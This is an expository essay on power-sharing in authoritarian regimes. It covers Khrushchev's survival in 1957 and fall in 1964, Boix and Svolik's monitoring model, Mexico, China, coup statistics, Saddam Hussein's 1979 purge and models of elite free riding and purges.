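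The plotters confronted Khrushchev at a Presidium meeting on 18 June. They had seven of its eleven full members, including the prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin. The encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group* says they were relying on the Presidium's practice of choosing its own leader and leaving the larger Central Committee to approve the choice. According to the article, Dmitri Shepilov joined them against Khrushchev, his patron, probably because he thought Khrushchev was bound to lose.

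Khrushchev insisted that the Central Committee should decide. Anastas Mikoyan, who supported him, later told its members that the plotters had become "carried away with arithmetics". Mikoyan wrote in his memoirs that everything depended on how the news reached the Central Committee. Its members would have approved Khrushchev's removal if the Presidium had presented it as a decision, he wrote, but they learned of it as a dispute and so could take sides.

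The army and the KGB, the security service, helped Khrushchev get his hearing. Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister and a hero of the Second World War, told the Presidium on the first afternoon that the army would not support removing anyone from the leadership. He also gained time and put the plotters on the defensive by raising their part in Stalin's mass executions. Military aircraft flew Central Committee members to Moscow.

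A group of these members, mostly military and security officials, repeatedly asked to join the Presidium's meeting. When the Presidium refused, the KGB's head, Ivan Serov, suggested to Marshal Ivan Konev that the two of them go in uninvited. Maksim Saburov, one of the seven, later admitted saying "today military officers, and tomorrow tanks". The plotters had a majority in the Presidium, but they could see that the military and security officials opposed them.

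Zhukov's loyalty was less certain than it looked. He had visited some of the plotters beforehand, although Khrushchev said this was to find out their intentions. During the Presidium's meetings, Zhukov proposed replacing the post of first secretary with a less powerful one, which would have saved Khrushchev but limited him. Leonid Brezhnev, then a supporter of Khrushchev, asked Zhukov which side he was on and told him the decision would depend on it.

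Serov recalled that some Central Committee members waited to see which side was winning before they signed the demand for a full meeting. Historians also differ over who deserves credit for Khrushchev's rescue, and the article *She Saved Him* argues that they have overlooked the role of Yekaterina Furtseva, one of his closest supporters. According to the Cold War International History Project, the result was still in doubt when the Central Committee met on 22 June, but by the third day it was clear that the committee, the army and the security services would back Khrushchev.

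The title of the committee's decree of 29 June named only Molotov, Kaganovich and Georgy Malenkov (reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'*). Leaving out the other four may have made it easier for them to submit, and it hid that most of the Presidium's full members had opposed Khrushchev.

Boix and Svolik consider these events consistent with their model, because the participants weighed the strength of the two camps, their own prospects under each leader and the chance of being on the losing side. But the plotters had 64% of the votes in the Presidium, which would have been enough if those votes had measured power. The model can explain their defeat only if the army, the KGB and the Central Committee counted for more than those votes. That is a reasonable way to measure power, but when the plotters had to choose, they didn't know how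 much each would count.

Torigian also criticises theories that treat politics as an exchange, which assume that leaders compete for support within a defined group and that the army and police then enforce the result. Khrushchev won in 1957 even though he had antagonised his colleagues instead of bargaining for their support, and he overturned the majority's decision by taking it to a different body. Popularity didn't decide the outcome either. Khrushchev reportedly believed that Molotov would have beaten him by 95% to 5% in a public vote that year.

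Still, rules had some influence. When Zhukov offered to arrest the plotters, Presidium member Mikhail Suslov asked what crime they could be charged with, and Khrushchev did not take up the offer. He preferred a Central Committee vote that made his victory look legitimate, and the losers accepted the result.

### Khrushchev's fall in 1964

By October 1964, several of Khrushchev's defenders had changed sides. EBSCO's *Brezhnev Rises in Communist Ranks* recounts that Brezhnev's support for Khrushchev in 1957 had earned him full membership of the Presidium. Brezhnev now led the plot against Khrushchev, and Suslov joined it too. Khrushchev could no longer turn to Zhukov, whom he had purged only four months after Zhukov saved him. The KGB's new head, Vladimir Semichastny, was also with the plotters.

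The plotters were also more careful about whose support they sought. They spent a long time winning over regional party officials, who had seats on the Central Committee and disliked Khrushchev's new limits on how long they could keep their posts. Khrushchev was relaxing at his Black Sea villa when the committee was called to a secret meeting. According to Time's *A Hard Day's Night*, an early account that relied partly on leaks, he believed the Presidium was heavily in his favour because he had hand-picked seven of its other eleven members.

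*Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly*, a press report from the time, described most of the 170 Central Committee members as already in Moscow when the Presidium confronted Khrushchev on 13 October. The committee made the final decision, as it had in 1957, but this time the plotters had secured its support first, so Khrushchev had nobody left to appeal to. Macau Daily Times' *1964 Khrushchev ‘retires’ as head of USSR* recalls that the official news agency announced the committee had accepted his request to retire because of his age and poor health. Brezhnev replaced him as party leader.

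Both theories can explain why this plot worked. By approaching people privately, the plotters could learn whether enough would defect, as Boix and Svolik's model requires. Bringing the committee to Moscow also let anyone still wavering see how many others supported the plot.

Khrushchev's removal is harder to explain by saying he had become weak. *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (Torigian 2022) presents it as a challenge to recent scholarship on authoritarian politics, arguing that he was still exceptionally powerful and that his deputies acted because they feared he was about to replace them. Boix and Svolik's model can accommodate that fear, since an ally who expects to lose his post has little to gain from loyalty and will accept a worse offer from a challenger.

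Khrushchev may also have made rebelling less dangerous. *The Anti-Party Group*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, notes that the plotters of 1957 lost their places in the Presidium and moved to minor state posts. Stalin, by contrast, had killed many of his opponents. In the worked example, reducing the punishment from 1.5 to 0.5 raises the chance of a successful rebellion against the strongest of the three rulers from 50% to 83%. There is no such figure for the Soviet Union in 1964, but Brezhnev and his allies had seen that people could survive a failed plot against Khrushchev.

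## How secrecy breaks the bargain and what rules and meetings repair

Khrushchev's deputies moved against him in 1964 because of what they feared he would do next. Allies often have to judge a ruler on fears like these. A minister knows his own budget, but the ruler knows much more about how much money came in, what he has promised to others and whom he plans to dismiss. A minister whose share shrinks can't easily tell whether the money ran out or the ruler kept it.

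Monitoring is the allies' ability to see whether the ruler is keeping the power-sharing bargain. Without it, allies who accept every excuse let the ruler plead poverty each year and pay them nothing, while allies who treat every shortfall as a betrayal may remove an honest ruler over a failed harvest. OpenAI's directors made a related complaint in 2023, when they said their chief executive had not been consistently candid with them.

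### When a bad year looks like a broken promise

Boix and Svolik include this problem in their model of rebellion. In a good year the regime has benefits worth 1 to share, and in a crisis it has nothing. Only the ruler sees which kind of year it is. He announces it, truthfully or not, and pays the allies. They see only the announcement and the payment, so if they receive less than he promised, they consider deserting to a challenger. Whether enough of them desert depends on what the challenger offers.

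| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ (mu) | The share of total power that the allies hold | 0.5 |
| β (beta) | What the ruler promises them in a good year for each unit of that power | 1 |
| μβ | The allies' total pay in a good year | 0.5 |
| π (pi) | The chance that a year is good | 0.8 |
| φ (phi) | The chance that a rebellion succeeds when the allies have received nothing | 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 |
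| δ (delta) | The ruler's patience, or discount factor: what a benefit next year is worth to him now, as a fraction of the same benefit today | 0.74 |

A ruler who withholds the allies' pay in a good year gains μβ at once, but has a probability φ of losing everything he expects to get from staying in office. Those future benefits have a value of V, which is worth δV to him today. He keeps the bargain as long as the expected loss from cheating, φδV, is at least the gain, μβ.

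Secrecy lowers V even for a ruler who never cheats. When a real crisis comes, his allies can't rule out that he is lying, so they may rebel. If a crisis comes in one year out of five, and the allies rebel each time with a 50% chance of success, an honest ruler has a 10% chance of losing office each year. Over ten years, his chance of losing office to a needless rebellion is about 65%. Since he may soon lose office whatever he does, he has less reason to behave well.

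If the allies could check the accounts, they would forgive a real crisis and rebel only over a real betrayal. Boix and Svolik suggest that the allies could get this information from regular reviews of revenue and spending, or from a council that the ruler has to consult on major policies. Everyone also knows the rules of such bodies, so if the ruler cancels a meeting or withholds the figures, the allies can treat that as a warning in itself.

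The least patience a ruler needs to keep the bargain is:

without institutions: δ = μβ / (μβ + φ(π − μβ))

with institutions: δ = μβ / (μβ + πφ(1 − μβ))

With the values in the table above, the formulas give these results:

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (φ) | Patience needed without institutions | Patience needed with institutions | What a ruler with patience 0.74 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Keeps the bargain either way |
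| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | Keeps it only with institutions |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | Breaks it either way |

In the middle row, future office is worth 1.20 to the ruler without institutions and 1.54 with them. With institutions, his expected loss if he cheats therefore rises from 0.44 to 0.57, while the gain stays at 0.5. Opening the accounts deters him from cheating even though it doesn't make a rebellion any more likely to succeed.

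Institutions help most where crises are common. If 95% of years are good and φ is 0.5, they reduce the patience a ruler needs only from 0.69 to 0.68, but if just 60% of years are good, they reduce it from 0.91 to 0.77. Boix and Svolik assume that meetings fully reveal the year's benefits, which no real committee does, but they expect similar results if the allies all receive much the same imperfect information.

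In the three rows, the allies' threat weakens but what they receive stays the same. In a footnote, Boix and Svolik add that a stronger ruler also needs fewer allies, so he gains less by cheating them. This can outweigh the weaker threat. In the earlier worked example, tripling the ruler's share of power cut the chance that cheated allies would remove him from 70% to 50%, but it also cut their share from 0.5 to 0.3. If the weaker and the stronger ruler both promise 1 per unit of power, the stronger one needs patience of 0.55 without institutions and 0.52 with them, less than the weaker one needs.

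The prediction is clearer for a ruler who grows stronger after making the bargain. He still owes his allies the same pay, but they are less able to remove him. Once they can't remove him at all, φ is zero and both thresholds rise to 1, which is more patience than any ruler in the model has.

### Stalin's Politburo

The Politburo was the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, and it was called the Presidium when most of its members tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957. From 1919 until Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, its members generally made the main decisions together and followed rules on membership, agenda and procedure. They did so again after Stalin died in 1953. In between, according to Boix and Svolik, the written rules stayed essentially the same, but Stalin made the key decisions with a group of four to eight men. He chose the group's members and agenda, and decided where and when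 it met, often late at night. Nobody kept a record, and men joined or left without formal election or expulsion.

Since the written rules barely changed, they can't explain the difference. Boix and Svolik attribute it to the balance of power, arguing that after the purges no rebellion by Stalin's allies could have unseated him. As evidence, they cite two periods when his hold loosened for reasons largely unrelated to the committee. The first was the Second World War, when his associates regained some independence in running their parts of the bureaucracy. Stalin attacked them personally, one after another, as soon as the war ended.

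The second period began in 1950, when Stalin's health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. The rest of the group kept meeting without him, as a bureau of the Council of Ministers (the Soviet government). They met 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952. Unlike Stalin's gatherings, these meetings had a fixed membership, set agendas, committees and a division of responsibilities. These practices became the basis for collective leadership after his death.

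This comparison is useful because the country, the party and the inner circle were much the same whether or not Stalin was present. But busy ministers may have adopted meetings, agendas and committees only because somebody had to run the government while he was away. There is also no sign that the meetings protected the deputies from Stalin himself.

After 1953, the revived rules helped the colleagues who tried to oust Khrushchev in 1957 see that he was increasingly acting alone. Their attempt is consistent with the model, in which better information prevents only rebellions based on a mistake. If the allies have good reason to distrust the ruler, regular meetings may help them find out sooner.

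### Mexico's ruling party

In the first four decades after independence in 1821, Mexico had more than 50 presidents, or about one every nine months. Boix and Svolik expect such turnover where power-sharing has failed but the ruler can still be removed. He gives his allies nothing, and they stay only until someone offers them more.

Revolts over the presidency continued after the revolution that ended Porfirio Díaz's long rule in 1911. In 1923 half the army joined a revolt against President Álvaro Obregón's choice of Plutarco Elías Calles as his successor. Obregón later tried to return to office and was assassinated. Calles then called for Mexico to stop being a "one-man country". He barred the top generals from running for president and persuaded the main parties to join a single National Revolutionary Party, which later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI. About a quarter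 of the army rose against him when the party held its founding convention in March 1929. The government easily defeated the revolt, which Boix and Svolik describe as the last insurrection in Mexican politics.

They argue that the party worked because it gave factions a place to share information and make demands. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) emphasises careers instead. In its model, a potential rival decides whether to build his own organisation. Without one, he is too weak to punish the dictator, who can ignore him, but with one he may be strong enough to prefer seizing power to accepting any payment. A dictator can escape this dilemma by letting a party control appointments. As long as members expect the party to last and to promote them, they can wait for a better post.

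Powerful men need a better prospect than a minor office, and Magaloni argues that Calles provided one by ruling out re-election for presidents, himself included. The presidency then opened up every six years, so an ambitious politician could wait his turn instead of plotting.

Mexico's experience fits the career explanation at least as well as the information explanation. The best-documented changes were to who could hold office and for how long, and there is little evidence about what the factions learned from one another inside the party. The economy also grew steadily after 1930, which could have made rebellion less attractive. Still, a fixed term is easy to monitor, because allies can see whether the president has left office, even though they may struggle to check the budget.

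Two accounts of the succession agree that no president could choose himself, but they differ on how much control he had over who came next. Meng and colleagues describe each president as hand-picking his successor. Boix and Svolik agree that presidents had extraordinary influence, but say the choice had to suit the party bureaucracy, its allies in the labour movement and the governing class in the legislature and the states.

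### Collective leadership in China

Deng Xiaoping introduced regular meetings and limits on office in China after the Cultural Revolution, hoping to prevent another leader from dominating the party as Mao Zedong had. According to Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, began meeting weekly in the 1980s, and the full Politburo met monthly from 1987. The party's general secretary had to report regularly to the Politburo on the Standing Committee's work, and to the larger Central Committee on the Politburo's work.

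According to Tung and Wu (2021), in *What Can Comparative Authoritarianism Tell Us About China Under Xi Jinping*, China's top leader served no more than two terms as head of the party, the state and the military commission. Only the presidency had a formal term limit, and the limits on the other two posts were understandings. Members of the Standing Committee were expected to retire if they were over 68, and the top leader was supposed to be only "the first among equals".

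Tung and Wu credit Deng's system with two decades of stability at the top, although the rules didn't always determine who held power. When Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang Zemin, Jiang remained chairman of the military commission for two more years. His informal influence lasted through nearly all of Hu's time in office and made it hard for Hu to discipline members of other factions.

Xi Jinping became leader in late 2012 and broke with the system. He lifted the two-term limit on the presidency and concentrated power in his own hands, while courts tried several senior figures, including retired ones. Boix and Svolik's model allows for this outcome, since no set of meetings can hold a ruler to the bargain once he has become too strong. But the model starts from the change in power and doesn't explain how it happened. Colleagues who met Xi every week should have been well placed to notice him gathering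 power, and the theory doesn't explain why they failed to stop him. Tung and Wu make the same criticism of research on authoritarian institutions more generally, calling it too static to explain how such institutions change.

### Legislatures and rulers' survival

Individual cases that suit a theory are easy to find, so Boix and Svolik also tested theirs on dictatorships across the world from 1950 to 1999. They looked at legislatures, counting only those with their own elections, because they thought a dictator would find these harder to manipulate than a party or a council. Legislatures are common in dictatorships, and the share of regimes with one fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s.

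The first test was of where dictators create legislatures. A ruler whose country depends on a single export can control the income and use it to hire subordinates, so he should need fewer allies and have less reason to set up a legislature. Each year, a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one in a highly diversified economy, compared with 1 in 28 in an economy with only one export. The end of the Cold War, which cost many dictators their foreign backing, raised the chance in single-export economies from 3.6% to 6.9% a year.

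Other results were less favourable. Oil exports had no significant link with legislatures, although oil is the obvious example of income that a ruler can control. Dependence on a few exports also had no significant effect on whether an existing legislature survived. This result matters more than the one about creating legislatures, because the theory's main warning is that rulers who become stronger will abandon the institutions they already have. The end of the Cold War made existing legislatures more likely to survive, but so many things changed around 1990 that the date is a poor measure of the balance of power inside a regime.

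The second test compared how leaders lost office between 1945 and 2001. Coups accounted for 20% of the 345 exits in dictatorships with a legislature and 58% of the 195 exits in those without one. Leaders with a legislature were twice as likely to leave through natural causes, at 14% against 7%, and stayed in office an average of 8.47 years against 6.06. Many exits fell into a mixed category that included assassinations, civil wars and interim leaders. The gap remains when those are left out, with coups making up 32% of exits with a legislature and 75% without one.

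Countries with legislatures may also differ in other ways, such as income. Boix and Svolik therefore estimated the risk of a coup at each point in a leader's tenure, controlling for income, growth, population and the type of regime. With a legislature, the risk was about one-eighth as high. The result held in a smaller sample where they also controlled for how the leader had come to power, which matters because leaders who take office in a coup tend to close legislatures and may be easier to overthrow. Legislatures had no significant link with leaders' natural deaths, which is reassuring because a legislature shouldn't affect when a leader dies of natural causes.

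### Which coups do institutions prevent?

If institutions work by reassuring the ruler's allies, they should do little to stop plotters who were never part of the bargain. Kim and Sudduth tested this by separating reshuffling coups, which keep the ruling group, from regime-change coups, which replace it. They argue that allies usually carry out the first kind and people outside the ruling coalition the second. An officer in a distant garrison has no seat on the party's committees, and his resentment may even grow as he watches others receive money and influence through them.

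The study covered 118 autocracies from 1946 to 2010, with one observation per country per year and 3,540 in all. These countries had 310 coup attempts, 117 aimed at a reshuffle and 193 at a change of regime. The model estimated the chance of each kind in a given year, with and without a party that supported the regime. It allowed for income, growth, population, whether the leader came from the military, the end of the Cold War and the time since the last coup.

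A support party was associated with a fall in the annual chance of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9% to 1.9%, and a legislature with a similar fall. Neither had a statistically significant effect on attempts to change the regime, which made up 62% of all attempts. This suggests that these institutions protect the bargain between a ruler and his allies but protect less against everyone else in the state.

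A party can also reassure officers who have a place in its leadership. Where a support party existed, soldiers sat on its executive committee in 61% of the years studied. They could both monitor the ruler and call on troops, so giving them reliable information may prevent a coup more directly than giving it to civilians.

Kim and Sudduth go further and conclude that institutions have no meaningful effect on regime-change coups. This is too strong. They counted an effect as meaningful only if it reduced the chance of such a coup by at least 80% of its average level, so even an institution that halved the risk would not have counted. They estimate that parties reduce the risk by about a fifth, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about two-fifths to a slight increase. That range rules out a very large effect, but parties could still reduce the risk by a useful amount.

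An institution's powers and membership seem to matter more than its name. When a party's executive committee could make policy independently of the leader, the odds of a reshuffling attempt were about three-quarters lower than in similar countries without such a party. For support parties in general, the reduction was about half. Legislatures reserved for the regime's own people cut the odds by about two-thirds, while those with elected opposition parties had no significant effect. These results fit the idea that institutions prevent palace coups by giving allies a place to observe and influence the ruler.

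Boix and Svolik's eightfold reduction also looks high. When Kim and Sudduth combined both kinds of coup attempt, legislatures reduced the odds by only about 13%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. But Boix and Svolik counted only coups that removed the leader, whereas Kim and Sudduth included failed attempts and accepted a wider range of bodies as legislatures. In further tests, Kim and Sudduth found that legislatures significantly reduced successful coups. Even so, the result depends too heavily on these choices to support a precise figure.

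### Are institutions only a sign of weak rulers?

A ruler who lets a committee overrule him may have been too weak from the start to prevent it. A review by Anne Meng and two colleagues describes her theory that rulers are most vulnerable when they first take office. One who starts out weak has to share power at once or face a coup. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, had to share power because he lacked broad support. Félix Houphouët-Boigny had led Côte d'Ivoire to independence and was popular enough to govern without doing so. On this view, institutions and coups may both depend on how strong the ruler was at the start.

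Kim and Sudduth argue that their finding would be more convincing if insecure rulers were the ones who create parties, because regimes with parties should then suffer more coup attempts, yet they suffer fewer. But a ruler whose allies could easily remove him also has good reason to give them what he promised, and allies who receive it have less reason to rebel. An even balance of power could therefore produce both a legislature and a low risk of coups, even if the legislature itself did nothing to prevent them. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Boix and Svolik's theory also predicts that legislatures appear where allies are strong.

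Kim and Sudduth address part of the problem with two further comparisons. They first matched years with institutions to years without them that were similar in income, growth, population, period, the leader's background and the time since the last coup, and found much the same pattern. The pattern also held when they compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, can't be the whole explanation. However, neither comparison can rule out a change in the balance of power between a ruler and his allies as an explanation, because researchers can't measure that balance directly. The link between institutions and fewer reshuffling coups is therefore well supported, but it remains uncertain how much of it the institutions cause.

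### Sharing money and sharing power

Some parties and legislatures may not meet Meng and colleagues' strict definition of power-sharing, because they distribute money without giving anyone power. Cabinet ministers in autocracies often receive large salaries, cars, houses and government contracts for their families. In 2006, Russia's ruling party, United Russia, set up commissions to decide which areas would get development projects funded by oil revenue. These benefits keep people loyal while they last, but they don't by themselves give people the power to stop the ruler from taking them away.

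One way to deter that is to give allies control over decisions the ruler depends on. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament met regularly, controlled military funding, and passed one-year budgets that did not renew automatically. The king therefore had to return to Parliament for money, and its members could refuse him. They had information about his finances and could act on it by withholding funds, whereas allies in the model of monitoring have to rely on the threat of rebellion.

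Most autocratic institutions are much weaker. Meng and colleagues note that many ruling parties collapse after their founding leader dies. Parties that existed before the regime took power usually have their own base of support, but a party that a sitting president creates tends to stay under his personal control. A ruler may sincerely want to reassure his allies through a party or a court, but if he could easily close it, they have no reason to believe him. In Sudan in 2019, for instance, the military promised elections within 39 months, but no institution was strong enough to hold it to the promise.

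Regular meetings don't solve this problem by themselves. Stalin's colleagues could see that he was ignoring the Politburo's rules, but they couldn't do anything about it. Monitoring protects allies only when they can punish what they discover, whether through a vote or through control of money or troops.

Even when a ruler obeys the rules, it is hard to know why. He may fear a coup, or he and his allies may have come to accept the rules as normal. Meng and colleagues point out that the two look alike from the outside, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The difference shows only when the allies lose the ability to remove him, because a ruler who obeyed out of fear can then stop calling the meetings.

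## How rulers outgrow or purge their allies

Allies usually lose the power to remove a ruler gradually. He might put a loyal officer in charge of the capital's garrison one year, take over the intelligence budget the next, and later stop consulting the cabinet about promotions. No single step is worth a rebellion, but together they can leave his allies unable to remove him. Svolik (2009) models this process in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, distinguishing contested autocracies, in which the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler with a coup, from established autocracies, in which he has grown too strong for that.

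### How small grabs add up

In each round of Svolik's model, the ruler decides whether to take some power from his allies. The allies see only an unreliable sign of his decision, such as a promotion that might have an innocent explanation. They then choose between staging a coup, which may fail, and doing nothing. If the ruler takes power and isn't overthrown, he starts the next round stronger, so a coup against him is less likely to succeed.

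A simplified example shows why the allies hesitate more after each power grab. Suppose they keep everything if a rebellion succeeds and lose everything if it fails. They also eventually lose everything if they tolerate a ruler who is cheating them. When a rebellion has a 70% chance of success, they should rebel once they are more than 30% sure that he is cheating. After a few power grabs, the chance falls to 50%, and they need to be more than 50% sure. At 20%, they need to be more than 80% sure. Evidence that would have justified a coup at the start no longer does, so the ruler can be less careful about hiding what he does.

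Gehlbach and colleagues trace this result to the commitment problem combined with the allies' poor information. If the allies could see every power grab as the ruler made it, the threat of a coup would deter him from starting.

The model also implies that most rulers should fall early, while a minority stay for decades. Suppose three successful power grabs make a ruler safe from coups, and that the risk of a coup removing him is 50% at the first, 40% at the second and 30% at the third. Out of 100 rulers, 50 fall at the first grab, 20 at the second and 9 at the third, which leaves 21 established. Those 21 should eventually leave through death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion.

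Many autocrats rule only briefly, and a few rule for a very long time. The risk of a coup tends to fall the longer a ruler has been in power.

However, the risk of a coup could fall with time in office even if no ruler gained power. If some rulers are consistently more skilled than others, crises will bring down the less skilled ones early. Most of those still in office after 15 years will be skilled, and coups against them will be rare. If this is the whole explanation, time in office should make no difference once researchers control for the worst crisis each ruler has survived. Both processes are probably at work, and researchers can't tell from the overall decline how much each contributes.

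Some rulers don't fit the pattern. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, found that leaders who took power in a coup had an unusually low risk of falling to another one for about three years, after which the risk rose. A long reign didn't protect Stroessner, who fell to a coup after more than three decades in Paraguay. An established ruler can later lose that position through old age or a quarrel over the succession.

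### Saddam Hussein's purge of July 1979

Iraq's Baath Party took power in a coup in July 1968, and General Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president. His younger relative Saddam Hussein had no military career, but he ran the party's security services and soon became deputy chairman of the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's top decision-making body. Over the next few years, the two men pushed out officers who could have rivalled them. Hardan al-Tikriti, a former defence minister, lost his last government post in 1970, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait the following year. Saddam meanwhile filled the security services with people who owed him their careers.

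On 16 July 1979 al-Bakr resigned, officially because of poor health, and Saddam became president. Six days later, Saddam gathered several hundred senior party members in a Baghdad hall and had the meeting filmed. Muhyi Abdul-Hussein Mashhadi, the council's secretary, who had reportedly objected to the handover, confessed to a plot backed by Syria. Guards then led out more than 60 alleged accomplices one at a time as their names were called, while others in the hall shouted their loyalty to Saddam. A special court condemned 22 of the accused to death, including five members of the council, and Saddam made party colleagues serve in the firing squads.

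By then Saddam's rule was already established, in Svolik's sense, or killing so many of the council's members openly would have provoked a coup. He had made his most important power grabs during the previous decade, while he was still al-Bakr's deputy, mostly through appointments to the security services. Al-Bakr was one of the people who lost power as a result, and his resignation may itself have been a palace coup. In Svolik's model, a single ruler grows stronger at his allies' expense, whereas in Iraq an ally outgrew first the ruler and then the other allies.

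The filmed meeting also made it harder for the survivors to coordinate. Each man could see that nobody was objecting and that everyone else could see it too. Those who joined the firing squads then shared responsibility for the killings, so the victims' friends would have been less likely to trust them. Sudduth notes that Saddam later did the same to army officers, announcing the names of those he suspected and executing them in front of their colleagues. He stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003.

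### Why strong allies may wait for one another

Saddam's allies may have been too weak to resist him by 1979, but some rulers have overcome allies who looked strong. Suharto gradually reduced Indonesia's army from an equal partner to an instrument of his presidency. In Russia, Vladimir Putin at first had to deal with powerful business owners, security officials and technocrats left over from Boris Yeltsin's government, but neutralised them over time.

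One explanation is that each ally is less likely to act when there are many strong allies. All of them are safer if somebody restrains the ruler, but each hopes another will take the risk, which economists call free riding. Boix and Svolik assume in their model that allies don't free ride. That assumption fits a rebellion that brings in a new leader with his own followers, but it fits less well when the aim is to block a single appointment, because every ally then benefits whether or not he helped.

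Game theorists study this with a simple game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one ally can stop the ruler's power grab alone. Every ally gains 4 if it is stopped, but any ally who acts loses 1. A sole ally would certainly act. If several allies reason alike and choose independently, the chance that nobody acts is 6% with two allies, 18% with five and 21% with ten.

A 2026 statistical analysis tested this idea using 2,515 yearly observations of autocracies since 1946. It measured resistance by attempted reshuffling coups and analyzed those by officers and those by party officials separately. If free riding matters, officers should be less likely to act when the party is strong, and party officials should be less likely to act when the army is strong. Both predictions held. The chance of a military attempt fell from more than half where the party had little or no power to close to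 zero where it was strong.

The first of those figures is too high to describe a typical year in an autocracy, since Kim and Sudduth's data show only about three reshuffling attempts per 100 country-years. It probably applies only to regimes whose elites might rebel, which the model behind the newer result separates from regimes whose elites are content.

A further test concerned armies that rely heavily on armoured vehicles. These vehicles are slow and hard to use in a city, which makes a coup harder for officers to stage, so party officials in such countries have less reason to expect the army to act for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the army's mechanisation was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of a coup by party officials. That is a relative increase, and such coups are rare, so the absolute change is small.

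These results have possible explanations other than free riding. A strong party may watch its officers closely or give them what they want, and either could make them rebel less even if they expected no help from anyone. Allies may also stay quiet because they fear that a rival faction will side with the ruler. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where he shares power widely.

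The model by Acemoglu and his coauthors shows how mutual fear can protect a ruler. If a leader with power of 20 joins the earlier group of four, whose members had 3, 4, 5 and 10, the four together outweigh him by 22 to 20. But the man with 10 knows that the three weaker members would remove him next, so he won't help oust the leader, and the others are too weak without him. Gehlbach and colleagues note that the man with 20 could be Stalin, and the man with 10 his security chief, Beria.

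Allies who are free riding, each waiting for another to act, might move once someone takes responsibility for going first. Rival factions that distrust one another would instead need some assurance about what will happen to them after the ruler falls.

### Why rulers fear capable allies

Allies who can defend a regime can also overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler who underfunds his army reduces the danger from his generals but is less protected against other threats. In Tunisia, President Ben Ali limited the danger of a coup by keeping the army small.

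The same problem affects the choice of ministers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a vizier, or chief minister. A competent vizier can judge well whether a challenger is strong enough to win, which helps him protect the ruler but also helps him see when he would gain from treachery. A mediocre one is worse at judging this, so he is safer staying loyal. A ruler with many enemies may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier, even though such a ruler most needs good advice.

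Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Their careers were unusually dependent on him, though one case can't establish that he chose them because they were less able to threaten him. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported the plan, and the war went much worse than he had expected.

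A minister who is harmless when he takes office may later become a threat. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) models an autocrat whose ministers become more useful with experience but also more capable of staging a coup. The autocrat has to watch both whether a minister could stage a coup and whether he would risk a good post for a chance at the top one. Dismissing experienced ministers limits the danger but leaves the autocrat with less useful replacements.

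Paine argues that sharing power with rivals to placate them also strengthens their threat to overthrow the ruler. An ethnic leader who joins the cabinet may stop planning a rebellion in his home region but be well placed to stage a coup in the capital.

### Why regimes born in rebellion are different

Some regimes seem to escape the guardianship dilemma. Anne Meng and Jack Paine studied African regimes that came to power by winning a rebellion, such as those in Mozambique and Uganda. These regimes have lasted unusually long, even though their rulers often give senior military posts to people with standing of their own.

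Meng and Paine attribute this to the war and its aftermath. Leaders and commanders learn to rely on one another during years of fighting. After victory, the rebels usually replace the old army with their own, so the new generals belong to the ruling movement and have a stake in the regime's survival. The ruler can therefore let them control troops at less risk to himself. In a regime that inherits a colonial army, by contrast, the officers may have no ties to the politicians they are supposed to protect.

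It is hard to know how much of this the struggle itself creates, because quarrelsome rebel movements are less likely to win. The bonds can also keep the movement in power without keeping its leader there. Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980 after a guerrilla war. In November 2017 Mugabe, then 93, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, a fellow veteran of the war with close ties to the generals. The army took control of the capital about a week later. Mugabe resigned, Mnangagwa replaced him, and ZANU-PF stayed in power.

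### When rulers purge their allies

Mugabe's dismissal of Mnangagwa was an attempted purge, meaning the removal of an ally from a post that gave him power. Its failure illustrates the puzzle that a ruler seems to have most reason to purge when he fears a coup, which is also when his allies are best able to respond with one.

Sudduth gives several examples. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement and within 17 hours had arrested both the replacement and Sharif.

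These men moved against allies who were still strong. Sudduth argues that rulers do better to purge when their allies are temporarily weak. In the two-period model behind this argument, a coup would succeed with probability p₁ now, or p₂ later if the ruler did nothing. A purge of size c reduces the later probability to p₂/(1 + c). But the allies see the purge before it takes full effect, so they can still rebel now, with probability p₁ of success.

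Suppose p₁ is 0.3 because the army is recovering from a crisis, and p₂ is 0.6. If the ruler carries out a purge of size 1, the later chance falls to 0.3. The allies gain nothing by rebelling today, because their chance will be just as good later. A larger purge would push the later chance below 0.3 and provoke them into acting at once. The most the ruler can get away with is therefore:

c = p₂/p₁ − 1

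In effect, the ruler makes his allies' temporary weakness permanent. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the formula gives zero, and even a small purge would provoke a coup. If the allies are stronger now than they expect to be later, they have reason to rebel even if he doesn't purge them.

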